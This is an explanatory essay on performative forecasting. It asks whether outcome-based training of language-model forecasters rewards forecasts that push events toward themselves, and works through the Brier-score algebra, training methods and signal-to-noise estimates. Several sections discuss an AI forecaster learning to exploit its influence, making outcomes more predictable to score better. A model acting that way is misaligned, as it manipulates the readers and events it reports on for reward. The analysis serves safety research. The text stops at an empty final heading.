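# Does training reward a forecast for influence when it barely moves its outcome?

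## How can a forecast be scored on an event it has helped to bring about?

Some forecasts change the events they describe. Suppose a newspaper has an AI system that estimates the probability of a run on a certain bank, and prints the figure. Depositors read it before deciding whether to take out their money. A high figure leads some of them to withdraw, and if enough do, a bank that would have survived may fail. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Economists have long studied the mechanism. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) describes how a rumour of withdrawals can fulfil itself, and Diamond and Dybvig argue in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance and Liquidity* that even "healthy" banks can fail in a run. How often sound banks fail this way is disputed, but the example only requires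 that a higher forecast makes a run more likely.

Weather forecasts don't change the weather. A New York Times article quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* contrasts this with elections, noting that someone who reads of a 20 percent chance of rain and leaves the umbrella at home has not changed the odds of rain.

The difference matters for AI because developers now train language models to forecast by rewarding them according to how events turn out. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model reads a question about a future event, states one probability, and receives a reward that depends on whether the event happened. *FutureWorld* (2026) does this with questions that are still open when the model answers them. If a forecasting service were trained this way,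 some readers would act on its forecasts. The reward would then depend, perhaps very slightly, on a forecast's effect on the event as well as on its accuracy. Would such a small effect consistently push training toward influencing outcomes, or would it be lost in the randomness of events?

### The quantities involved

*Resolution* is the moment when an event's outcome becomes known and someone can score the forecast. The word also means a single scored case. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, give the example of a question dated 12 December 2023, on whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June 2024. It resolved yes on 14 March 2024. The outcome, y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

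The *announced forecast*, r, is the probability that the model states on a particular occasion. The *event probability*, q, is the true chance of the event once that forecast is out. For rain, q does not depend on r, but for the bank it does. The *influence slope*, ε, is the change in q per unit change in r. A forecast is self-fulfilling when the slope is positive and self-defeating when it is negative, as when a forecast that a candidate is nearly certain to win leads that candidate's voters to stay at home. A 2014 projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases may be a real example of a self-defeating forecast, since it helped to set off the international response that kept the number far lower.

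The slope is large in Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example. They assume a curve relating the published forecast to the chance of a bank run, and its slope is 0.4 at a forecast of 10 percent and a little over 1.2 at 60 percent. They chose the curve to make a mathematical point, so these slopes are not measurements of any bank.

A *fixed point* is a forecast that still equals the event probability after the forecast has had its effect. The bank curve has three, at 10, 60 and 90 percent, and a newspaper could print any of them and be right. Other situations have none. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70 percent. One patient has a 90 percent risk without the extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. A forecast above 70 percent lowers the risk to 20 percent, while any other forecast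 leaves it at 90, so no forecast matches the resulting risk. This can happen because the risk jumps at the threshold. When the event probability varies smoothly with the forecast, there is always at least one fixed point. If the slope also stays between −1 and 1, as it does when the forecast has little influence, there is exactly one fixed point and therefore only one honest forecast.

### What the score rewards

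The usual reward is the *Brier score*, −(y − r)², where y is the outcome and r is the forecast. The minus sign makes higher scores better. A forecast of 0.8 scores −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an honest probability earns the highest score on average. If the event has a fixed 80 percent chance, a forecast of 0.8 averages −0.16, while 0.7 and 0.9 both average −0.17. But as Oesterheld and colleagues make explicit, this guarantee assumes that the forecast cannot affect the event.

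Once the forecast can affect the event, it also matters that honest forecasts do not all earn the same score. On a fair coin the honest forecaster averages −0.25, on an event with an 80 percent chance −0.16, and at 90 percent −0.09. Hudson notes that every strictly proper rule gives higher expected scores where outcomes are more extreme. At the bank, honest forecasts would average −0.09 at both the 10 percent and 90 percent fixed points, against −0.24 at 60 percent, so the Brier score rewards near-certain failure and near-certain survival equally, and both more than an uncertain outcome.

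### One update, one outcome

A language model's answers depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The *gradient* of the reward is a list of how fast the reward would rise or fall as each parameter increases slightly. Training consists of many gradient updates, each of which moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the reward. To see which way these updates move a forecast, it is enough for now to treat r itself as the number being adjusted and ask how the expected score changes when r increases slightly.

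However, training has only one outcome per event to score, so the expected score is never available. A forecast of 0.8 for an event whose chance really is 80 percent needs no correction. But if the event happens, the score's slope at 0.8 is +0.4, and the update raises the forecast. If it does not happen, the slope is −1.6, and the update lowers the forecast four times as hard. Over many such events the updates cancel (0.8 × 0.4 equals 0.2 × 1.6), but each one moves a correct forecast away from the true chance.

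Lee and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of labels. A single outcome is always 0 or 1, so it is far from a hidden probability of, say, 0.6, and a prediction market's price is likely to be a much better estimate. The average outcome of enough similar events is a better estimate than the market price, but enough such events may be hard to find. Their example, the American presidential election, happens only once every four years. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes outcome rewards for live questions as sparse and delayed.

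### The split into accuracy and influence

With probability q the event happens and the score is −(1 − r)²; otherwise it is −r². The expected score is therefore

−q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r².

Raise r slightly. Two things change. The forecast moves relative to the event, and with q held still this contributes 2q(1 − r) − 2(1 − q)r, which simplifies to 2(q − r). But q does not hold still. It moves at the rate ε, and each unit of probability that passes from "does not happen" to "happens" replaces a score of −r² with one of −(1 − r)². The difference between those two scores is r² − (1 − r)², or 2r − 1. The whole derivative is

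2(q − r) + ε(2r − 1).

The first part, 2(q − r), is the *accuracy term*. It is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high, so it moves the forecast toward the event probability. The second part, ε(2r − 1), is the *influence term*, which exists only because the forecast changes the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) derives the same two terms, with an extra penalty for forecasters who fail an audit.

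When the slope is positive, the influence term is positive for forecasts above 0.5 and negative for those below, so it pushes forecasts away from 0.5. For example, a forecaster who has said 80 percent scores better if the event happens, and saying 81 percent makes it slightly more likely to happen. When the slope is negative, the term pushes forecasts toward 0.5, because a more extreme forecast makes the outcome it favors less likely. At exactly 0.5 the term is zero for any slope, because the score is −0.25 whether or not the event happens, so changing the event's probability doesn't improve the expected score.

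Chan's numerical results follow this pattern. When the event probability drifts toward the forecast, the score-maximising expert overstates chances above one half and understates those below. When extreme forecasts push the probability back toward one half, as in the election case, the distortion is reversed. Chan proves that under either kind of influence, and for any strictly proper rule, not just the Brier score, reporting the original probability is never optimal unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. The proof concerns an expert who knows how the world will respond and chooses the best-scoring forecast accordingly. A model in training does not start with that information, and whether its updates contain the influence term depends on the training method.

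### A running example

Suppose a model forecasts a yes-or-no event and its *central forecast* is 0.8. Language models do not give the same answer every time, so its announced forecasts vary around 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the *exploration spread*. The reward is the Brier score. The influence slope is 0.01, and the fixed point is 0.8, meaning that announcing 0.8 makes the event probability 0.8.

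A slope of 0.01 is a weak effect. If the announced forecast is 0.85 instead of 0.8, the event's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.8005, or one additional event per 2,000 such cases.

| Announced forecast | Event probability | Accuracy term | Influence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.7995 | +0.099 | +0.005 | +0.104 |
| 0.80 | 0.8000 | 0 | +0.006 | +0.006 |
| 0.85 | 0.8005 | −0.099 | +0.007 | −0.092 |

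One spread away from the centre, the accuracy term is between 14 and 20 times as large as the influence term and brings the forecast back. At the centre, the accuracy term is zero, leaving only the influence term of 0.006. Training therefore still pushes the forecast upward even when the model has learned to be exactly right. The forecast cannot move far, because the accuracy term returns as soon as the forecast leaves the fixed point, but how far it moves depends on the length of training and many other factors.

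### Where the question came from

The worry grew out of work on *oracle AI*, the proposal to make powerful systems safer by limiting them to answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pointed out that such a system still affects the world through its answers, and proposed rewarding it only when nobody reads them. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, published two years later, is the best-known version of the idea. In it, a system built only to predict well ends up moving share prices and votes, and one character reflects that a bleak but predictable future would keep its error rate low. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that such a system would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, and offered the prize for accounts of how it could go wrong.

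Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same phenomenon from more ordinary cases. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) starts with a lender that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it judges them likely to default, which makes default more likely. The paper also analyses a biased coin whose bias shifts with the forecast, and the ε in its formula corresponds to the influence slope here. The forecast that is accurate given its own effect and the forecast with the lowest average error are the same for an ordinary coin, but they differ for this one whenever ε is not zero.

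Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein warn in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that judging an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable. An incentive here means that forecasts that do this score highest, but training won't necessarily find them. With an influence term of 0.006, there are two reasonable but conflicting expectations about whether it will.

One argument is that the influence term is too small to matter in training. Raising the announced forecast from 0.8 to 0.85 improves the average score, through influence, by about 0.0003. By chance, the event may or may not happen, and that changes the score on a single case by 0.60 or more, which is at least about two thousand times as much.

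The other expectation is that training can find small regularities even when outcomes depend heavily on luck. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on realised outcomes and improved its Brier score by 27 percent, so a model can learn something from noisy outcomes. Random pushes on the model during training partly cancel out. With a hundred times as many cases, a steady push adds up to a hundred times as much, while the typical sum of the random ones grows only tenfold. However, the model in *Future-as-Label* had large errors to correct, which is much easier to learn than a slope of 0.006. This argument also assumes that the steady push is present in the updates and keeps the same direction from one question to the next.

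## Which training methods contain a push toward influence?

The influence term is part of the slope of the expected score. Training methods estimate this slope from forecasts and outcomes rather than calculating it directly, and some of these estimates omit the influence term. More data doesn't restore it, because averaging more updates only makes the estimate of the accuracy term more precise. Comparing the push toward influence with the noise therefore makes sense only for methods whose estimates include the influence term.

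Whether a training method pushes a model toward influencing outcomes depends mostly on how the developer matches forecasts to outcomes. A developer can train on events that resolved long ago, on outcomes that followed the model's published forecasts, on a separate outcome for each sampled forecast, or on one outcome that several samples share.

### Events that have already resolved

*FutureWorld* describes earlier outcome-trained forecasters, including the 14-billion-parameter model mentioned above, as learning only from static sets of resolved questions. The developer gives the model information from before the event and scores its answer against the recorded result. The answer can't change that result, so the influence slope is zero, which makes the influence term zero under any training algorithm.

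This leaves open what the model will do once people read its forecasts. One model might report its honest probability, while another might pick whichever forecast has the highest expected score, including the forecast's own effect on the event. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out that both would do equally well on historical data. They see some reason to expect honesty, since both models have to estimate the probability, and maximising the score then takes extra calculation that doesn't improve training performance. Their argument is about which habit is simpler to learn, and nobody can test it using the training scores, because they are the same either way.

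Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal to reward only forecasts that nobody reads would make the slope zero for future events too. Hudson and Treutlein see a practical problem, which is that people who want an answer will probably rephrase the question. The visible answer to the rephrased question can then affect the event on which the developer scores the hidden forecast.

### Retraining on what happened next

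Suppose instead that a service publishes its forecasts, waits for the events, and retrains its model on the results. In ordinary supervised learning, the update for one case is the derivative of −(y − r)² with the outcome y held fixed, which is 2(y − r). Over many cases with the same forecast, y averages out to the event probability q, so the average update is

2(q − r).

This is only the accuracy term. The outcome reflects the published forecast's effect, because q is the probability *after* publication, but the update contains no information about how a different forecast would have changed the outcome. In the running example, the average update at 0.8 is therefore exactly zero, because the influence term's 0.006 is absent.

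Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, trace the difference to the order of two operations. The influence term appears if training averages the score over outcomes and then differentiates it, but not if training differentiates the score for the outcome that occurred and the results then average out over many outcomes. A "stop gradient" is a programming instruction to treat a quantity, here the event probability, as a constant when calculating a gradient. Training of this kind can settle only at fixed points, which are honest forecasts, and if there are several, the starting point affects which one it reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some different procedures, including prediction markets, also end at or near fixed points.

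Forecasts can still be self-fulfilling under this kind of training. In a comment on John Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy imagines a predictor that announces either A or B at random, in proportion to how often it has seen each. When it announces A, A happens 99 percent of the time. When it announces B, B always happens. If it starts by announcing each half the time, B happens in 50.5 percent of cases, so the predictor announces B slightly more often, which makes B more common again. Eventually it announces only B. No update rewarded it for influencing anything; its estimates followed frequencies that its own announcements had shifted. So the absence of an influence term means only that training doesn't favour a forecast because of its effect on the event.

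### Publishing each sampled forecast

In *policy gradient* methods, the model samples an answer, the developer observes the reward, and training makes the answer more likely if the reward was better than some benchmark, such as the average reward on recent questions. This procedure doesn't hold the outcome fixed while varying the forecast. A reward above the benchmark makes the forecast more likely whether the reward came from accuracy, influence or luck.

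Suppose a service publishes 0.75 on half of a large set of similar questions and 0.85 on the other half. If forecasts had no effect, the event would happen 80 percent of the time in both halves, and both forecasts would score −0.1625 on average. With a slope of 0.01, the event happens slightly more often where the service said 0.85 and slightly less often where it said 0.75. The average scores become −0.16215 and −0.16275, so training favours the higher forecast. Dividing the score difference, 0.0006, by the forecast difference, 0.1, gives 0.006, which equals the influence term.

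The same holds for any spread of forecasts around a centre p, as long as the influence slope ε is constant. The slope of the expected score is then linear in the forecast r, so its average over the samples equals its value at the centre, 2(q − p) + ε(2p − 1), where q is the event probability when the forecast is p. This average includes the full influence term, ε(2p − 1).

Treutlein and Hudson also conclude, without giving numbers, that policy gradients would lead to the forecast with the highest expected score, including the effects of the forecast itself. They say the same of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the average reward for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest estimate.

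For this to happen, each published forecast must have its own outcome. A service can't publish both 0.75 and 0.85 for the same presidential election and see what follows from each, so it can only compare across questions that it treats as similar. Questions about individuals meet this condition more easily, as when a service tells thousands of students how likely each is to pass a course.

Training can push toward influence only if the forecast that the developer scores is also the one that people read. A service could instead sample two forecasts, publish one, and score the other against the outcome. The scored forecast would then have no effect on the event, so its good scores couldn't be due to influence. Treutlein and Hudson mention decoupled approval, which similarly separates actions from the feedback on them.

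### Several samples, one outcome

Developers often train language models with *group-relative training*, most commonly GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model answers the same question several times, and training rewards each answer according to how far it beats the group's average. Training usually scores all the answers to a forecasting question against the same outcome, because the event happens only once.

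What follows is a derivation from the Brier score, not a result taken from a published source. Take n sampled forecasts r₁ to rₙ and a shared outcome y. Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and sample i scores

−(y − rᵢ)² = −y + 2y·rᵢ − rᵢ².

Write r̄ for the group's average forecast and m for the average of the squared forecasts. Subtracting the group's average score leaves

2y(rᵢ − r̄) − (rᵢ² − m).

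The −y was the same for every sample, and it has gone.

Suppose the service publishes one of the samples, or their average, and this raises the event probability by a small amount δ. The expected score of sample i rises by (2rᵢ − 1)δ. But the other samples gain almost as much, so its score relative to the group's average rises by only 2(rᵢ − r̄)δ. For a forecast of 0.85 in a group that averages 0.8, the expected score rises by 0.7δ, but the relative score rises by only 0.1δ.

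The remaining 0.1δ reflects accuracy, because the event has become slightly more likely and the higher forecasts are therefore slightly closer to the truth. It also averages out, since the published forecast is below the centre about as often as above it, so δ is negative about as often as positive.

If the two samples are 0.75 and 0.85 and the service publishes 0.85, the event probability is 0.8005 and the higher forecast outscores the lower one by 0.0001 on average. If it publishes 0.75, the probability is 0.7995 and the lower forecast outscores the higher one by the same average amount. When each is equally likely to be published, there is no net push. With separate outcomes, the higher forecast had a consistent lead of 0.0006.

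So the influence term cancels to first order. The cancellation is exact when the samples are symmetric around the centre. When the centre is near 0 or 1, the samples are likely to be lopsided, which leaves a remainder that shrinks as the exploration spread narrows.

The same argument applies to explanations. If one sample's persuasive wording makes the event more likely, every sample that forecast 0.8 gains equally, whatever its wording, so the persuasive sample gets no advantage.

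Hudson proves a closely related result for competing forecasters. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so if one shifts the distribution of outcomes, its competitors' gains offset its own. Group-relative scores have the same form up to a constant factor. With four samples, a score relative to the whole group's average is three quarters of the score relative to the average of the other three. Hudson's theorem applies to separate agents in equilibrium, not samples from one model, but the subtraction works the same way. Hudson also trained models in a toy environment that rewarded manipulation. Those trained on the competitive score did not become manipulative, and when a model had already learned to manipulate, competitive training removed the behavior faster than just taking away the incentive did.

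If each sample goes to a different audience and has its own outcome, the samples no longer share the same −y, so the subtraction doesn't remove the influence term. A live service that grouped its answers this way would keep that term, as ordinary policy gradients do.

The original form of GRPO also divides each relative score by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This creates a different distortion, without bringing back the influence term. With two samples, the higher forecast gets +1 whenever the event happens and −1 whenever it doesn't, however large the original difference in scores. If the event happens 80 percent of the time whatever the forecast, the higher forecast averages +0.6, so training would push the forecast toward 1 even though 0.8 is exactly right. With a positive slope, the influence term pushes in the same direction, so someone who saw a model's forecasts becoming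 more extreme could easily mistake this side effect for learned influence.

### FutureWorld as a live case

*FutureWorld* trains models daily, scoring four answers to each question against the same outcome. At 20:00 the system collects 500 questions from 72 websites that are expected to resolve the next day. The model answers each question four times and must run at least one web search before answering. At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up the results, gives each answer its Brier score, and updates the model by GRPO. An answer without a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible score. The system discards questions whose results it can't retrieve in time, which averaged 35.65 percent of questions over five days of observation. The researchers trained three models, of between 3 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days each.

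The questions are about real future events, so influence is possible in principle. But the paper describes no step in which anyone outside the project sees the forecasts. The only outside contact it describes is the models' search queries, which go to Google through a commercial interface. One of the paper's example questions is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F on a given day, and it is hard to see how a search query could change that. The influence slope is therefore probably zero for nearly all of the questions. Even if some had a nonzero slope, its effect on the comparison between samples would cancel because the samples share the same outcome.

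The reported gains in accuracy and calibration are thus very unlikely to come from influence. Calibration error fell, which also suggests that if the researchers used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, the resulting distortion did not dominate in eight days. A commercial service could copy nearly all of this design and still have the full influence term in its training if it published one sampled answer per question and rewarded that answer relative to results on other questions.

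### Selection between whole models

Developers improve models through gradient updates, and also by training several versions and keeping the best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how this selection affects a learner that can make its own future data easier to predict, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

In their supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for each. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The learner fails the test if it accepts a somewhat worse score now to get a better one later.

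Learners trained with plain gradient descent passed, almost never learning to exploit the loophole. The researchers then added an outer loop of *population-based training*, in which many learners train side by side and, at regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring fifth replace the worst-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that finds the loophole by chance, and selection then copies it. Learners also failed more often when selection happened more frequently.

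A companion test used a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next round's reward. The algorithm counted only the current round's reward, so it should have learned to defect. A basic policy gradient method did, but population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning with no outer loop cooperated in 10 of 30 runs from a specially prepared starting point, but always defected without that preparation. The failures arose because a learner that rarely changes its move mostly cooperates just after having cooperated, when rewards are high anyway, so cooperation looks better than it is.

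Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy that rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefits the next. Failures fell to nearly the baseline level in both tests, though cooperation still reached 20 percent with ten learners and the shortest interval. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made accuracy rise faster and users' interests drift faster. Rotation did not help there.

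In these tests the benefit of influence arrives one step later, and the basic policy gradient credited each move only with its immediate reward, so its success doesn't show that policy gradients ignore influence. When a forecast affects the event it is scored on, its own reward includes the benefit. The influence in these tests was also far stronger than a slope of 0.01, since a single prediction could remove all the randomness from another number. The failure rates therefore give little evidence of how often selection would find a weak effect.

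Treutlein and Hudson later extended the argument to automated searches over training settings. Such a search would favour settings that produce influential forecasters if it judged each setting by the total score over a whole training episode. Much again depends on whether the forecasters being compared share outcomes. If a company gives two versions of its model to different groups of users and keeps the one with the better Brier score, a version whose users make its forecasts come true has an advantage. That advantage largely cancels if both versions forecast the same public events. *FutureWorld* compared its nine daily versions of each model on the same 500 questions, which is the safer kind of comparison.

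### Can gradient learning pick up influence at all?

In 2019, Maxwell and Lukas Finnveden disagreed about this in the comments under Maxwell's post. Maxwell argued that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of updating a model on small batches of data, "is not going to play the future forward" to find out how predictions feed back into the data. Finnveden replied that if a system makes predictions about the real world and its loss depends on what happens afterwards, training will select for models whose predictions come true.

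Finnveden and Maxwell had different training methods in mind. Finnveden accepted that an ordinary gradient treats the data as constant, and when he asked about training by reward, Maxwell answered, "Fair enough, I was thinking about supervised learning." The algebra supports Maxwell on resolved events and supervised retraining, and Finnveden on policy gradients where each sample has its own outcome. Neither considered several samples sharing one outcome, where training by reward also lacks the influence term.

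Part of Finnveden's argument does apply to supervised retraining. When readers respond strongly to a forecast, as in the bank example, a forecaster has to allow for their response to be accurate. Retraining can therefore teach a model how its forecasts affect events, even though it never rewards the model for exploiting those effects.

Evan Hubinger and Maxwell disagreed about whether a model would connect such knowledge to itself. Hubinger argued that a model with enough information about its own predictions would reuse its prediction machinery to represent itself, because storing the same information twice is wasteful. Maxwell replied that training data usually contains nothing about the model. That seems true of most training sets, but less so for a widely read forecaster, whose forecasts would appear in the news it learns from.

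Hudson asks how forecasters could come to exploit their influence if nobody intentionally trains them through the effect of their predictions, and names four routes:

- The model itself searches, by design or because it learned to, and chooses its forecast by expected score.
- Some pressure other than gradient descent selects between models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
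- A model trained only on historical data generalises to a setting where it can influence outcomes.
- Developers build powerful models by some process that doesn't use gradients.

The word "intentionally" matters in that question. If a company trains a live service by policy gradient on the answers its customers saw, its updates include the influence term, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. This possibility is more ordinary than any of the four, and it requires no unusual abilities in the model.

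The routes through search and generalisation don't require an influence term in training. A model that had learned to search for the best-scoring forecast, and knew how its readers respond, could exploit a slope of 0.01 on its first day of use. It would gain little. In the running example, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.803 and the honest one is 0.8. But noisy outcomes during training would not prevent this, because the model would calculate the effect and would not need to have learned it from its scores. Noise matters when training has to find the effect from scores alone, as in selection between models and in policy gradients with separate outcomes.

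## How much does one resolved forecast reveal about its own influence?

When a service publishes each sampled forecast and scores it against its own outcome, the average training update contains the full influence term. In the running example, this term is a push of 0.006 toward higher forecasts. But each update also depends on whether the event happened, which is mostly luck, and the noise from a single resolution is about 800 times as large as the push.

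### The push and the noise in a single update

The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, subtracts a benchmark called the *baseline* from the reward. It then multiplies the difference by a factor that depends on how far the announced forecast was from the model's usual answer. If announced forecasts follow a bell curve with centre p and standard deviation s, this factor is (r − p)/s², as set out by Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*. With R for the reward and b for the baseline, the update to the central forecast is

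(R − b)(r − p)/s².

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model announces only 0.75 and 0.85, equally often. The spread is then 0.05, the factor is −20 or +20, and the average score, which serves as the baseline, is −0.1625. A forecast of 0.85 scores −0.0225 if the event happens. That beats the baseline by 0.14, so the update is 0.14 × 20, or +2.8. The other cases work the same way:

| Announced forecast | Update if the event happens | Update if it does not | Average, no influence | Average, slope 0.01 |
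|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | +2.8 | −11.2 | 0 | +0.007 |
| 0.75 | −2.0 | +8.0 | 0 | +0.005 |

Without influence, the updates in each row cancel exactly. With a slope of 0.01, the small change in the event's probability makes both averages slightly positive, and their mean is the influence term of 0.006. The individual updates are much larger, ranging from 2.0 to 11.2 in size.

The general formula for the noise has two parts. The scores that a forecast near p gets for the two outcomes differ by 2p − 1. The outcome itself has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.4 for an event with an 80 percent chance. Luck therefore gives the score a standard deviation of |2p − 1|√(q(1 − q)), or 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The factor (r − p)/s² has a standard deviation of 1/s, or 20. Since luck has almost nothing to do with which forecast the model happened to announce, the standard deviation of the update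 is approximately the product of the two:

|2p − 1|√(q(1 − q))/s = 4.8.

The average push is ε(2p − 1). Dividing its size by the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio for one resolution:

εs/√(q(1 − q)).

In the running example this is 0.01 × 0.05/0.4 = 0.00125, or one part in 800.

The numerator, εs, is how much the model's own variation typically changes the event's probability. Here it is 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. The denominator is the event's randomness.

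The factor 2p − 1 measures how much better the forecast scores when the event happens. It cancels because it is the same whether the forecast or chance made the event happen. Changing the scoring rule would hardly help, for the same reason. A logarithmic score would change the push and the main part of the noise by the same factor, so their ratio would stay about the same.

Constant factors in the training algorithm also leave the ratio of push to noise unchanged, since they only change the size of the steps. For example, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), which compares several policy-gradient methods on uncertain outcomes, notes that GRPO without its division by the standard deviation gives an estimate proportional to an unbiased one.

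Leaving out the baseline, as Han and Yang do in their analysis of REINFORCE, would raise the noise in the running example from 4.8 to about 5.8, because every update would also contain the average score multiplied by the random factor. The push would then need about 44 percent more resolutions to stand out equally well. Using a single baseline for questions of different difficulty gives a noise level between these two. If the service used −0.25, the average score on coin-flip questions, a question at 0.8 would need about 14 percent more resolutions than with its own average score as the baseline.

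### Where the approximation fails

The formula counts only the largest source of noise. The outcome also affects how the score compares a forecast of 0.85 with one of 0.75, and forecasts far from the centre score slightly worse on average. For a bell curve centred on the fixed point, with a small slope and the average score as baseline, the variance of one update is

q(1 − q)(2p − 1)²/s² + 12q(1 − q) + 10s².

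The simple formula counts only the first term. In the running example, the three terms are 23.04, 1.92 and 0.03, so including all three raises the standard deviation from 4.8 to 5.0. This increases the required number of resolutions by about 8 percent.

The simple formula's error is much larger near 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the push and the first term of the noise are both zero, but the second term, which the formula neglects, remains. The formula still gives a ratio of 0.001 there. With a spread of 0.05, the second term is larger than the first for any central forecast between about 0.41 and 0.59. At 0.55, it would take about 16 million resolutions for the push to be two standard errors from zero, while the simple formula gives 4 million.

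A large spread causes the same problem. For a central forecast of 0.8, the neglected noise becomes as large as the term that was kept at a spread of about 0.16. At that spread, the bell curve also describes the forecasts poorly, since it would put about one in ten above 1. A constant influence slope is harder to justify over such a wide range, too.

### How many resolutions it takes

Over N independent resolutions, the push adds up N times while the typical sum of the noise grows only by √N. The average push therefore stands √N times the ratio away from zero, measured in standard errors. Setting this equal to z and solving for N gives

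N = z²q(1 − q)/(ε²s²).

A common threshold is z = 2. If forecasts had no influence, chance would produce a result at least that far from zero about 5 percent of the time. For an event with an 80 percent chance, the formula gives these numbers of resolutions:

| Influence slope | Ratio at spread 0.05 | Resolutions, spread 0.10 | Resolutions, spread 0.05 | Resolutions, spread 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
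| 0.1 | 0.0125 | 6,400 | 25,600 | 640,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00125 | 640,000 | 2.56 million | 64 million |
| 0.001 | 0.000125 | 64 million | 256 million | 6.4 billion |

An effect ten times smaller needs a hundred times as much data. So does a spread ten times smaller, because the slope and the spread enter the formula only as a product.

Counting events gives the same answer. Suppose the service publishes 0.85 on 1.28 million questions and 0.75 on another 1.28 million. With a slope of 0.01, the event should happen 1,024,640 times in the first group and 1,023,360 times in the second, a difference of 1,280. The standard deviation of that difference due to chance is 640, so the expected difference is two standard deviations.

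This is also a fairly lenient definition of detecting the push. If the expected result is two standard errors from zero, about half of such studies will fall below that threshold by chance. An analyst would need about 5 million resolutions to have an 80 percent chance of passing it.

Nearly certain events are less random, so fewer resolutions are needed. At a 95 percent chance, with the same slope and spread, the formula gives 760,000. But a model probably varies its answer less when it is nearly sure. If the spread were half as large, the requirement would rise to about 3 million, which would erase the advantage.

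An ordinary forecasting error takes far less data to detect. If the model's central forecast is 0.75 and the event's probability is 0.80, the accuracy term is 0.1, and its estimate is two standard errors from zero after about 7,000 resolved forecasts. Detecting a slope of 0.01 equally clearly takes more than 300 times as many.

### Why the model has to vary its answers

The exploration spread includes only variation in the model's answers to the same question, or to questions it treats as the same. A model that always gives 0.1 for one event and 0.9 for another has no exploration spread. The second event will happen more often than the first, mostly because it was already more likely before the forecast.

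With no spread the ratio is zero, and training on separate outcomes can't teach the model anything about its influence, because it never sees what would have followed a different forecast. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*. An agent chooses among three options, always picks the first, and receives a noisy reward. The standard update for the chosen option multiplies the reward, less the baseline, by one minus the probability of choosing that option. If the agent is certain to pick the first option, that probability is 1 and the update is zero, whatever the reward. In the same way, a forecaster that chose from a list of possible probabilities and always answered 0.80 would stay at 0.80.

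As Garg and colleagues acknowledge, softmax policies, which language models use to choose each word, never become completely certain, but being nearly certain is almost as bad. If a model answers 0.80 in 98 percent of cases and 0.75 or 0.85 in 1 percent each, its spread is about 0.007, and with a slope of 0.01 it needs 128 million resolutions, 50 times as many as in the running example.

The bell-curve model fails in a different way as the spread shrinks. Its updates become larger and more erratic instead of going to zero, because each one contains the factor (r − p)/s². Han and Yang calculated this effect exactly for simple control problems, such as pushing an object to a target position. Their noise-to-signal measure is variance divided by squared signal, the inverse square of the ratio used here. When the agent's actions varied much less than its starting position, this measure grew in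 inverse proportion to the variance of the actions. The forecasting formula, q(1 − q)/(ε²s²), has the same form, with the randomness of the event in place of the random starting position.

Training for accuracy also tends to reduce the spread. Varying around the right answer worsens a forecaster's average Brier score by about s², or 0.0025 in the running example. If training can adjust the spread as well as the centre, this penalty pushes the forecaster toward giving the same answer every time. By a calculation similar to the one above, the push to narrow the spread is two standard errors from zero after roughly 20,000 resolutions. That is less than a hundredth of the number required for the influence push, so a model may lose most of its variation long before training provides a reliable signal about influence.

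Han and Yang saw a related pattern in their control problems, where the best policy is deterministic. Training could reach nearly deterministic policies with exact gradients, but it often failed to converge with gradients estimated from samples, because the noise in those estimates grew as the policy approached the optimum.

Developers can keep the spread from collapsing by adding a bonus for varied answers, and many do so for other reasons. Someone who wanted to measure the influence slope could also add random noise to the published forecasts, which widens the spread directly.

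### One reward for many questions

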